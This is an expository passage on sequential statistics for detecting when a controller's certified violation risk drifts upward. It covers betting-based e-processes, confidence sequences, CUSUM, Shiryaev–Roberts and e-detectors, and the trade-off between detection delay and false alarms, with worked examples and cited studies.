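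When the risk after drift is unknown, the gambler can divide the starting wealth among several stakes. The average of several e-processes is itself an e-process, provided the weights do not depend on the data. Suppose a quarter of the wealth goes to each of four stakes, aimed at V = 0.07, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If V is 0.10, the wealth on the second stake is enough to trigger the alarm once it has grown 400-fold, which takes about 290 episodes instead of 223. In return, the test can detect a rise to 0.07.

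The gambler can also learn the stake from the record. Timans and colleagues use the formula

λₜ = (m − ε)/(s² + (m − ε)²),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the earlier observations. They set the stake to zero if m is below ε and cap it at 1/(2ε). The formula is an approximation to the ideal stake and is cautious for rare violations. At m = 0.10 it gives 0.54, about half the ideal value, and a constant stake of this size would take about 274 episodes to raise an alarm.

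In *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans apply the same kind of test to software that follows an object through a video. They calculate the stake from a window of recent data, which is about two seconds long when the object's true position is available. Ville's inequality still holds because the window contains only past data.

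They also smooth the quality score with a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.25. Smoothing the violation record this way would invalidate a test of V, because after a single violation the smoothed record would stay above 0.05 for the next five clean episodes, and the wealth would grow in each.

### Confidence sequences

A test only checks whether V exceeds ε, but the operator may also want to know how large V is. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every episode, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true value. We can construct one by running a separate betting test against every possible value v and keeping the values whose tests have not raised an alarm. The true value drops out only if its own test raises a false alarm, which has probability at most α by Ville's inequality.

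For yes-or-no data with a constant V, one such sequence keeps every v for which

(n + 1) C(n, k) vᵏ(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > α,

where k is the number of violations in n episodes. The left-hand side is 1 divided by the wealth of a gambler who bets against v and spreads the starting wealth evenly over all alternative risks between 0 and 1. After 400 episodes with 40 violations, the interval for α = 0.01 runs from 0.051 to 0.170. It has just excluded the certified level.

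Raising an alarm when the lower end of the interval rises above ε is also an anytime-valid test. It takes about 380 episodes, longer than the test aimed at 0.10, because the gambler also bets on risks far from 0.10, including some below 0.05. After 1,000 episodes with 10 violations, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.030. An upper end below 0.05 is evidence that the certificate is true, provided V has not changed. Recertification looks for the same evidence using a test with the null hypothesis reversed.

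Before deployment, Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's risk and add a tolerance to set an alarm threshold. Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the risk in operation exceeds this threshold. In one simulation, the upper bound, calculated from 1,000 labelled observations, was about 0.025 above the estimated risk. The tolerance was 0.05, so the lower bound had to exceed the original estimate by about 0.075. A scenario certificate makes this threshold calculation unnecessary because ε is already a fixed limit.

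One of their experiments started from a guarantee much like a scenario certificate. They tuned an image classifier to output a set of labels so that, with 95% confidence, the set would miss the correct label with probability at most 0.1. They then added fog to the images at three levels of severity and tested the miss rate with a tolerance of 0.05. Only the heaviest fog consistently raised an alarm.

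### What the test bounds when the risk varies

If V changes during operation, a confidence interval can describe the average risk so far or the current risk, and these may differ greatly. Suppose V is 0.01 for 1,000 episodes and then 0.10 for 400, with 50 violations in total. The formula above gives an interval from 0.019 to 0.061, which contains the average risk of 0.036 but excludes the current risk of 0.10.

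To monitor the average risk, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace their betting bounds, which require a constant mean, with a bound based on an empirical Bernstein inequality. In their simulations, the betting bound was tighter only for small samples, so they lost little tightness by switching. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the risk is at most ε in each episode given the past. An alarm from their test is evidence that the risk exceeded ε at some point, but the risk may have since fallen back to ε or below.

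With a fixed stake, the betting test is also valid for the average risk. In the running example, each factor is rˣ/(1 + ε(r − 1)), where r = 2.11 and X is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If we replace ε with the true risk pᵢ in each episode, every factor has an expected value of exactly 1, so Ville's inequality applies to their product. Among positive numbers with a given average, the product is largest when all of them are equal, so the product of the terms 1 + pᵢ(r − 1) is at most (1 + ε(r − 1))ⁿ as long as the average risk is at most ε. The gambler's wealth therefore cannot exceed the product with the true risks. If the average risk never exceeds ε, the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

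This matters in the earlier storm example, where the risk is 0.30 on stormy days and 0.005 on calm ones. If the first storm comes after ten calm days, the average risk at the end of that day is only 0.032, which the fixed-stake test allows. A test whose stake is based on a recent window doesn't have this allowance. The stake rises during the storm, when the risk given the past is above 0.05, and the test may well raise an alarm that day.

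Betting once a day can protect the test against storms, even early ones. Timans and colleagues average the factors within a batch, which amounts to a single bet on the batch's violation rate. As with thinning, the null hypothesis is then true if each day's weather is independent of the previous day's.

When violations do not cluster, betting once a day detects an excess more slowly than betting on every episode. With a stake of 10, a day with ten violations multiplies the wealth by 1.5. At a constant V of 0.10, the alarm therefore takes about 12 days, compared with just over two when betting on every episode.

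### Evidence lost during quiet operation

The calculations so far assumed that V was too high from the start, but the controller in the running example usually begins with V near 0.01. While V stays there, the logarithm of the test's wealth falls by an average of 0.0466 per episode, so after 1,000 episodes, or ten days, the wealth is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. If V then rises to 0.10, the wealth has to recover this loss before it can reach 100, so the alarm comes about 2,480 episodes after the rise. That is nearly 25 days and about 248 violations, compared with just over two days and about 22 violations when V is 0.10 from the start.

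A long quiet history therefore slows this test, just as it slows a test of the average risk. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay of order

(ln(1/α) + T)/(λμ),

where T is the number of safe episodes and μ is how far the new risk exceeds ε. Their derivation uses an approximation suited to small stakes. With its constants included, it gives a worst case of about 1,090 episodes for the running example, less than half the actual delay.

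Their experiments show how much a recent window helps. They monitored about a hundred settings of a decision threshold at once, with a risk limit of 0.1 and a permitted false alarm probability of 0.1, and repeated each experiment 50 times. In the first experiment, the share of unfamiliar images given to an image classifier rose in steps. The second tested a classifier on satellite images from the five years after its training data. In the third, a model trained on data from a healthy naval gas turbine made predictions as the turbine wore out. They compared their method with a naive monitor that raised an alarm as soon as the average error passed the limit.

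| Data | Window | Betting test: mean delay | Naive average: mean delay | Naive average: settings with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | None | 563 | 408 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar images | 50 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | None | 262 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite images | 50 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Naval turbine | None | 1,416 | 1,373 | 0% |
| Naval turbine | 50 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

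The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these experiments, although the guarantee permitted them in up to 10% of runs. The window reduced the test's delay most on the turbine data, where gradual wear followed a healthy period. But a window of only ten observations increased the delay for the unfamiliar images from 349 to 394, probably because such a small sample makes the stake erratic.

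In the running example, a window of 100 episodes would have to contain at least six violations before any betting began, so the stake would stay at zero during almost all of the quiet period. The wealth would stay close to 1, and by a rough calculation the alarm would come about 400 episodes after the rise to 0.10.

This works less well when V is just below the limit. At V = 0.04, a window of 100 episodes contains six or more violations about a fifth of the time, so the gambler keeps placing losing bets and the wealth still shrinks over months of valid operation. Preventing this requires resetting the wealth when it falls too low, but Ville's inequality then no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

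## Detecting a change that starts at an unknown time

A single betting test loses its evidence during quiet operation because its only gambler starts at deployment. A change detector instead starts a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every episode, so one of them starts just after the drift and has lost nothing in the quiet period. The detector combines the gamblers' wealth into one number, and the operator raises an alarm when that number reaches a threshold.

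### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Suppose V is 0.05 up to some episode and 0.10 afterwards. The likelihood ratio Lₜ is the probability of episode t's outcome at the new risk divided by its probability at the old one. It is 0.10/0.05 = 2 for a violation and 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 for a clean episode, the same factors as in the betting test.

If we knew that the change came at episode k, the evidence for it after episode t would be the product of the ratios from Lₖ to Lₜ. We don't know k, so CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) takes the largest of these products over all k up to t. The best starting point is either t itself, which gives Lₜ, or an earlier episode, which gives the previous maximum times Lₜ. This leads to the recursion

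Cₜ = max(1, Cₜ₋₁) × Lₜ, with C₀ = 0.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds the products up instead of taking the largest:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ, with R₀ = 0.

The added 1 is the starting wealth of the gambler who joins at episode t. Both recursions use only the previous value, so the operator doesn't have to store each gambler's wealth. Here are eight episodes worked through by hand, with the wealth W of a single test for comparison.

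| Episode | Outcome | Single test, W | CUSUM, C | Shiryaev–Roberts, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Violation | 1.80 | 2.00 | 5.69 |
| 4 | Clean | 1.70 | 1.89 | 6.34 |
| 5 | Clean | 1.61 | 1.80 | 6.95 |
| 6 | Violation | 3.22 | 3.59 | 15.90 |
| 7 | Violation | 6.44 | 7.18 | 33.81 |
| 8 | Clean | 6.10 | 6.80 | 32.97 |

At episode 3, CUSUM restarts from 1 and the violation doubles it to 2, while the single test's wealth is still reduced by its losses in the first two episodes. The difference is small here but becomes very large over a long quiet period, because the single test's wealth keeps shrinking while CUSUM never falls below 0.947.

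R is always at least as large as C because it counts every possible starting point. When R is small, it also rises during clean episodes, and it would settle at 18 if no violation ever occurred. A moderate value of R therefore does not indicate drift.

### The classical optimality results

The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both the ARL and the detection delay. The classical problem is therefore to find the detector with the smallest delay for a fixed ARL.

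Page introduced CUSUM in 1954. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging a detector by its expected delay under the worst possible change time and the worst possible data before the change. For CUSUM, the worst data are those that leave C at 1 or below, so that no evidence carries over. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts that Lorden showed CUSUM is optimal by this measure as the ARL tends to infinity. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no detector with at least the same ARL has a smaller worst-case delay.

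Pollak's 1985 criterion is less pessimistic. It still assumes the worst time of change, but averages over the data before the change, given that no false alarm has occurred. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is nearly optimal by this criterion and exactly optimal by a different averaged measure, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009). *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) explains that Shiryaev originally studied a change in the distant future, after many false alarms. This setting fits a long-running controller quite well if its operator restarts the detector after each false alarm.

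These criteria assume that the change is permanent. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that they may be unsuitable when a change is temporary and an alarm after it ends is of little use. A week of unusual wind would be an example.

A more serious limitation for certificates is that CUSUM's optimality results require independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. A scenario certificate provides neither distribution, because it gives only an upper limit for V before the drift and no information about V afterwards.

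### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, removed the need for known distributions by replacing the likelihood ratios with e-processes. For the violation record, the betting factor 1 + λ(Xₜ − ε) can replace the likelihood ratio Lₜ in both recursions. With the stake λ = 1.053, it gives the same factors, 2 and 0.947, so the table above doesn't change. But the false alarm guarantee now holds for any sequence of risks before the drift, provided the probability of a violation given the past is at most 0.05 in every episode. The operator doesn't need to model how the risk varies.

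An e-detector is a non-negative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

at every stopping time τ when there is no change. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector because R_τ is the total wealth of all the gamblers who have started by time τ. Whether gambler j gets to start depends only on the episodes before j, and from then on this gambler's expected wealth is at most the initial 1, whatever the stopping rule. The expected total is therefore at most the expected number of gamblers, which is E[τ]. CUSUM is an e-detector as well, since the wealth of the richest gambler cannot exceed the total.

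The bound on the ARL follows in two steps. Let T be the first time that M reaches 1/α. If there is a positive probability that this never happens, then E[T] is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M_T is at least 1/α, and

1/α ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T].

The ARL is therefore at least 1/α. Here α is a rate per episode, unlike the α of a betting test. A threshold of 100 guarantees an ARL of only 100 episodes, or one day in the running example. To guarantee an ARL of a year, the operator needs a threshold of 36,500.

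At that threshold, if V is exactly 0.05, the true ARL of Shiryaev–Roberts is between one and two years, because the expected value of R grows by exactly 1 per episode and the violation that triggers the alarm can at most double R + 1. CUSUM's ARL is much longer, about 80 years. Shin and colleagues warn that 1/α can be a very conservative threshold for CUSUM, but that finding a smaller valid one is hard if the distribution before the change is unknown. They recommend Shiryaev–Roberts in that situation, since at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. Finding a valid threshold is easier for a yes-or-no record with a fixed stake, because additional violations can only increase C, so a threshold that is valid for V = 0.05 is also valid for every lower risk.

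Restarting makes false alarms more likely when violations cluster. In the storm example, the losses on calm days let a fixed-stake betting test tolerate a storm, but CUSUM erases those losses. A storm with 30 violations in 100 runs multiplies C by about 2 × 10⁷, so the first stormy day will almost certainly raise an alarm even though the certificate is true. Betting once a day on the day's violation rate restores the guarantee if the weather is independent from day to day. The threshold for an ARL of one year is then 365, because the ARL is measured in days. With a stake of 10, however, the daily test takes about 15 days to detect a rise to a constant V of 0.10.

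Shin and colleagues tested their method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that the team's chance of winning before the change, given all earlier games, was at most 0.49. They looked for an increase to 0.51 or more, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games. Both e-detectors raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, when the star player LeBron James returned. On points differences instead of wins, Shiryaev–Roberts raised the alarm in March 2015 and CUSUM in February 2016, at the same threshold.

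The size of the improvement was unknown, so they averaged e-detectors with different stakes, using 69 for the win record. The average is also an e-detector because averaging preserves the defining inequality. Taking the maximum instead does not generally preserve it.

They also measured how much this generality slows detection. In a simulation, the probability of a yes rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the target ARL was 500. CUSUM with the true new probability and an exactly tuned threshold had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A common alternative that estimates the new probability from the data, also with a tuned threshold, took up to 124. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector used neither the new probability nor a tuned threshold, but was faster than the optimal CUSUM for changes near observation 500. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which concerns the worst time of change.

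Theory also gives a reason to expect little loss. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, studied how to detect a rise in the mean from at most m to above m when the distributions before and after the change are unknown. They derived a lower bound on the worst-case delay of any detector with a given ARL and built an e-detector that attains it to leading order as the ARL grows. A violation record fits their setting with m = 0.05 if the episodes are independent.

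### What an average run length promises

For many detectors, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential when the threshold is high. If such a detector has an ARL of exactly one year, the probability of a false alarm within the first year is about 63%.

The ARL is only an average, and a detector can reach it in undesirable ways. A rule that raises an alarm at the first episode with probability one half, and otherwise after 73,000 episodes, has an ARL of about 36,500. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors exclude such behaviour. With a threshold b, they satisfy

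Prob(alarm by episode t) ≤ t/b

when there is no change. With b = 36,500, the probability of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3,000/36,500, or 8.2%. The operator may even choose the end of the period while watching the data, in which case its expected length replaces t. Ramdas also proves the converse. Any alarm rule that satisfies this stronger inequality for every such choice is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

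The bound for fixed periods does not by itself guarantee the ARL. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives the example of an alarm time distributed uniformly over the first γ episodes. The probability of an alarm by episode t is exactly t/γ, but the mean alarm time is (γ + 1)/2, about half of γ.

Ramdas's results also cover detectors that skip some runs. If the operator audits ten runs a day and updates the detector only with those, the ARL is measured in audited runs, as long as the decision to audit a run doesn't depend on its outcome. A threshold of 3,650 then guarantees an average of at least a year before a false alarm.

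### Bounding the chance of any false alarm

Some operators may want a stronger guarantee, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. A single betting test provides this guarantee through Ville's inequality. But no detector with this guarantee can keep its detection delay bounded for changes that come arbitrarily late.

To see why, suppose V stays at 0.01 forever and divide time into blocks of d episodes. The probabilities that the first alarm falls in each block add up to at most α, so they shrink towards zero. Now let V jump to 0.10 at the start of a late block. A violation becomes ten times as likely and a clean episode slightly less likely, so any particular sequence of d outcomes becomes at most 10ᵈ times as likely. The probability that the first alarm falls in that block therefore rises by a factor of at most 10ᵈ. For any fixed d, that probability is still close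 to zero if the block is late enough.

But the delay can grow very slowly. Suppose the gambler who starts at episode j receives 6/(π²j²) instead of 1. These amounts sum to 1 over all j, so the total wealth is an e-process, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, divide the error budget the same way among confidence sequences.

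If the drift begins after T episodes, the gambler who starts next has little initial capital and needs extra episodes to make up for it. With the stake aimed at V = 0.10, this adds about (0.5 + 2 ln T)/0.0207 episodes to the usual 223, so a tenfold increase in T adds another 223. The other gamblers can only make the alarm earlier. In the next table, the first two methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and CUSUM has a threshold of 36,500.

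| Quiet days before V rises to 0.10 | Single betting test | Restarts with a shrinking budget | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,480 episodes | At most about 920 | About 475 |
| 100 | 22,800 | At most about 1,140 | About 475 |
| 1,000 | 226,000 | At most about 1,360 | About 475 |

Spreading the budget more evenly across gamblers can shorten the delay. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses amounts proportional to 1/(j(1 + ln j)²), which shrink more slowly than 1/j². After 100 quiet days, this reduces the delay from about 1,140 to about 920 episodes. Starting one gambler a day instead of one per episode shortens it more, because the budget covers fewer starts. With the original 1/j² rule applied to days, the delay after 100 quiet days is about 700 episodes, plus up to a day's wait for the next gambler.

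Bounding the probability of any false alarm is therefore practical even over several years, if the operator divides the allowed probability among the detector's restarts. This bound makes most sense when a single false alarm would be very expensive. When the operator can investigate an alarm cheaply and then restart the detector, bounding the frequency of false alarms is enough and gives a shorter detection delay.

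### Detectors built from confidence sequences

A confidence sequence can also detect a change. Shekhar and Ramdas start a new sequence at every episode, using only the data from that episode onwards. For a certificate, the operator raises an alarm when no value of V up to 0.05 lies in all the intervals, for example because one interval is entirely above 0.05.

The proof that the ARL is at least 1/α uses e-detectors again. Each confidence sequence gets the value 0 until it first misses the true V, and 1/α from then on. A sequence ever misses with probability at most α, so its value has expectation at most 1 at any stopping time, and the sum of these values over all the sequences is an e-detector. If V is constant and at most 0.05, an alarm requires at least one miss, so the sum is at least 1/α when the alarm is raised.

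In the running example, the method is slower than CUSUM. With the binomial confidence sequence and an ARL of one year, when V = 0.10, an interval that starts at the drift takes about 680 episodes to exclude 0.05. The method's advantage is that it does not need a limit such as 0.05. If the operator allows every value from 0 to 1, the method raises an alarm when the intervals have no value in common, which is evidence that V has changed. It then has to estimate the original V from the early data, so it cannot detect a change that comes almost immediately.

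*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes an earlier method that uses one ordinary forward confidence sequence and starts a new backward one at every step. Each backward sequence processes the data in reverse, from the latest observation to the first. After a change, the forward intervals stay near the old value for a while, and the backward ones settle near the new value. The operator raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. This method guarantees an ARL of only about 1/(2α), half that of the later method. It also typically requires independent observations, because the statistical argument has to work in both directions of time.

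The same paper describes a method that uses a single forward sequence and raises an alarm when its latest interval no longer overlaps an earlier one. This bounds the chance of any false alarm, but the detection delay grows with the time before the change, roughly in proportion to the square root of that time when the change is late. In the running example with α = 0.01, a rise to 0.10 takes about 770 episodes to detect after ten days without a change and about 1,370 after a hundred.

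Saha and Ramdas extend e-detectors to problems in which nobody has specified which distributions count as normal, which they call non-partitioned. For each distribution that might have applied throughout, they add up e-processes started at successive times, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, and then take the smallest sum. The operator raises an alarm only when the data contradict every explanation without a change. If there was no change, the true distribution is one of those considered, so the smallest sum cannot exceed the sum for the true distribution, and the ARL guarantee follows.

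Compared with the confidence sequence methods, this approach adds a general proof that the delay is optimal to leading order for late changes, under conditions on the set of candidates. It also covers more kinds of data, including a two-state Markov chain with changing transition probabilities, which could represent calm and stormy weather that persists for several days. But it needs more computation, because an exact implementation has to do an update for every past starting point at each step.

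Saha and Ramdas show that the choice of guarantee matters even more in this setting, because a detector that bounds the chance of any false alarm has an infinite expected delay. The new distribution is also a candidate for the original one, so there is always some probability that the data after the change will look as if they had come from it all along, and the detector will never raise an alarm. They therefore bound the delay with high probability instead of in expectation.

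A non-partitioned detector checks whether V has changed, whereas a test against ε checks whether V exceeds ε. Suppose ε is 0.05. The detector can correctly raise an alarm when V rises from 0.01 to 0.03, or even when V falls, although the certificate remains true in both cases. If V is 0.10 from the first episode, the certificate is false, but there is no change to detect. The detector can therefore supplement a test against ε but cannot replace it.

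### Choosing the baseline

The operator must also decide which risk counts as normal. They can use a baseline of 0.05 to test whether the certificate is broken, or a baseline of 0.01, near where the controller's risk usually starts, to test whether the controller is performing worse than usual. A CUSUM tuned for a change from 0.01 to 0.10 multiplies its value by 10 after each violation and by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.909 after each clean episode. At V = 0.10, its logarithm grows by 0.144 per episode on average, seven times as fast as with a baseline of 0.05.

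This speed comes from treating much lower risks as evidence of a change. On average, the logarithm of C rises whenever

V ln 10 > (1 − V) ln 1.1,

that is, when V exceeds 0.0397. From about 0.04 upwards, the detector therefore moves steadily towards an alarm while the certificate is still true. With a baseline of 0.05, the corresponding point is 0.072. The following average times to an alarm are approximate and use a threshold of 36,500 for both detectors.

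| V | Certificate | Baseline 0.05 | Baseline 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | True | Practically never | 33 years |
| 0.03 | True | Practically never | 19 days |
| 0.04 | True | Practically never | 6 days |
| 0.06 | False | More than a year | 2 days |
| 0.10 | False | 5 days | Less than a day |

Even at V = 0.03, where C tends to fall overall, chance clusters of violations produce an alarm about every 19 days. An alarm from this detector is good evidence that V is above 0.01, but weak evidence that it is above 0.05. Alarms from the detector with the higher baseline are strong evidence against the certificate, but that detector can miss a risk of 0.06 for more than a year.

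The lower baseline also depends on the starting value of V, which the certificate does not guarantee. If V starts at 0.02 instead of 0.01, the average time to a false alarm falls from 33 years to about six months, even without any drift. The operator could estimate the starting risk from early operation, but after ten days the confidence interval would typically still include both values.

A baseline of 0.02 is a reasonable compromise, because fewer than one design in a hundred starts above it. A CUSUM tuned for a change from 0.02 to 0.10 begins to move towards an alarm at V = 0.0503, almost exactly the certified level. It detects a rise to 0.10 in about 120 episodes, instead of about 475 with a baseline of 0.05. But its ARL guarantee of one year holds only for risks up to 0.02, and at V = 0.04 it raises an alarm about every five weeks. The operator should therefore treat its alarms as a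 reason to investigate, and use the detector with a baseline of 0.05 to decide whether the certificate is still valid.

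## Setting the threshold: detection delay against false alarms

For a detector tuned to a specific change, one formula describes the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms to a first approximation:

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per episode once the change has happened. If the violation probability rises from p to q, then

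D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Evidence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as follows. Each observation after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln(ARL) nats before it can raise an alarm.

### The law in the running example

If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 days, which is an ARL of 10,000 episodes, the alarm threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats.

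| Change in V | D, nats per episode | Delay, episodes | Violations before the alarm | Extra delay for a tenfold ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.00099 | 9,280 | 557 | 2,320 episodes |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.0207 | 446 | 45 | 111 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.140 | 66 | 13 | 16 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.144 | 64 | 6 | 16 |

The last column is the same at every ARL because multiplying the ARL by ten always adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats. For a rise from 0.05 to 0.10, going from one false alarm per 100 days to one per 1,000 days adds about a day of delay. The size of the rise affects the delay far more than the ARL does, as it did for the betting test.

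### Why no detector does much better

Lorden proved that the formula is a lower bound for his worst-case delay, and Lai proved the same for Pollak's milder criterion. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes both results. Ram and Ramdas's proof shows where the logarithm comes from.

It again divides time into blocks, here of f episodes. If the ARL is at least A, there must be a block in which an alarm has probability at most f/A when nothing has changed, given that no alarm came earlier. Otherwise alarms would come too soon on average. Now let the change happen at the start of that block. Data that carry s nats of evidence become eˢ times as likely, and f episodes carry about fD nats. The probability of an alarm within the block therefore rises to at most about

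(f/A) × exp(fD).

If f is slightly shorter than ln(A)/D, this tends to zero as A grows. The detector then almost certainly raises no alarm during the block, so its delay is at least f.

The argument assumes independent episodes, one permanent change and a large ARL. The bound holds even if the detector knows both distributions. If the operator knows only that V was at most 0.05 before the drift, Ram and Ramdas replace D with the smallest divergence from any permitted distribution. For a violation record, the hardest case is V = 0.05 exactly, so the figures in the table still apply. For dependent data, Lai's more general result replaces D with the long-run average evidence per observation, if this average converges quickly enough.

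### How far to trust the figures

The law is more reliable for the extra delay than for the total delay. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the delay of an exactly tuned CUSUM as (ln(ARL) − constant)/D. In the running example, the constant is about 5 nats, more than half of the ln(ARL) of 9.21.

It is so large because a threshold equal to the target ARL is very conservative for CUSUM. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) approximates the ARL as a constant multiple of the threshold. For a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 the multiple is about 78, so a threshold of 10,000 gives a true ARL of about 21 years. A threshold of about 130 is enough for an ARL of 100 days. The next table compares the law with approximate CUSUM delays when the threshold gives exactly the stated ARL.

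| ARL, episodes | Delay by the law | CUSUM threshold | Delay of exactly tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334 | 16 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 446 | 130 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 557 | 1,300 | 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 669 | 13,000 | 420 |

Each tenfold increase in ARL adds 100 to 111 episodes in both delay columns. The lower bound holds only in the limit of large ARL, and 10,000 is far from that limit. At moderate ARLs the factor f/A in the proof matters, so the evidence needed is closer to ln(ARL/delay) than to ln(ARL). This suggests a better rule of thumb, delay × D = ln(ARL/delay), which gives 192 episodes, close to the 200 in the table.

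An operator can find the exact threshold by simulation, with V set to 0.05. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) does this for hospitals. Its target is the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period, which many operators will find easier to interpret than an ARL. Its example sets this probability at 0.05 over a year for a hospital that performs one operation a day. In the running example, the CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 meets a similar target, since its probability of a false alarm in the first year is just under 5% at V = 0.05. Its detection delay is about 410 episodes.

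*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the operating period plus the logarithm of 1 divided by the allowed false alarm probability. Operating for ten times as long therefore adds as much to this bound as cutting the allowed false alarm probability to a tenth.

### Rare violations

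Many certificates have an ε much smaller than 0.05. Statisticians have long experience with records of such rare events. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major field application of CUSUM to yes-or-no outcomes was to check whether a surgeon's mortality rate had risen above an acceptable baseline.

With 9.21 nats of evidence, the law gives the following delays.

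| Change in V | Delay, episodes | At 100 episodes a day | Violations before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 446 | 4.5 days | 45 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 2,350 | 24 days | 47 |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 24,000 | 8 months | 48 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 655 | 6.5 days | 6.5 |

The delay varies by a factor of more than 50 between the first three rows, but the number of violations hardly changes. When violations are rare and V rises by a factor r, the expected number of violations before the alarm is approximately

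ln(ARL) / (ln r − 1 + 1/r).

The certified level does not appear in this formula. Clean episodes are so common under both risks that each one provides very little evidence, so detection relies on how closely the violations follow one another, which depends on the ratio of the rates.

The figure of 24,000 episodes needs care because it is longer than the ARL itself. At ε = 0.001, an ARL of 10,000 episodes contains only ten violations, too few for the law to apply. A CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 takes about 22,000 episodes to detect the doubling, but its true ARL is about 40 million. One tuned to an ARL of exactly 10,000 would detect the doubling after about 2,500 episodes and five violations, but it would raise one false alarm for every ten violations in normal operation.

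A fairer comparison keeps the number of violations between false alarms the same. In the running example, an ARL of 10,000 episodes at V = 0.05 contains 500 violations, and the tuned CUSUM detects a doubling after about 20 violations. At ε = 0.001, an ARL containing 500 violations is 500,000 episodes long, and the tuned CUSUM detects a doubling after about 10,600 episodes and 21 violations.

This limits every monitor that learns only from violations. If the risk doubles, around 20 violations will occur before a detector with a reasonably low false-alarm rate can raise an alarm, and a better algorithm cannot change that much. That delay may be acceptable if a violation means a scratched part, but not if it means a collision, in which case the operator needs a signal that provides more evidence per episode. For example, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* monitors 33 features of a language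 model's output and estimates their divergence at about 3.5 nats per token, roughly 170 times what a violation record provides per episode when V rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

### When few outcomes have labels

Evidence also accumulates slowly if the operator learns the outcome of only a few episodes. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that answer a request only when they are confident enough, and whose answers have a certified precision. They simulated drift by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. With a shift of 2.5%, their monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

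The monitor's design explains much of this result, which is therefore weaker evidence against monitoring in general than it first appears. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at each of 40 checkpoints, for a total of 80 tests. It used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the tests. If the total permitted error is 0.05, each test has to reach a significance level of about 0.0006, which takes roughly seven nats of evidence.

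The 2,000 probes may be requests, of which only about 100 had labels, or they may all have had labels. If the error rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, each label would provide 0.0057 nats of evidence. With 100 labels, the total would be 0.57 nats, so we should expect any method to have a low detection rate. With 2,000 labels, the total would be about 11 nats, and a detector aimed at this change should usually have caught it. The low rate fits 100 labels better. In either case, 11.3% is the detection rate of one monitor with one label budget, and a CUSUM or an e-detector would not need to divide its error budget among checkpoints.

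### Gradual drift

When V rises slowly, the first episodes after it passes ε provide almost no evidence. An episode at V = 0.06 provides a twentieth of the evidence of one at V = 0.10. Liang and colleagues extend the law to this case. The delay is approximately the time the accumulated divergence takes to reach ln(ARL), and to first order no detector has a shorter delay.

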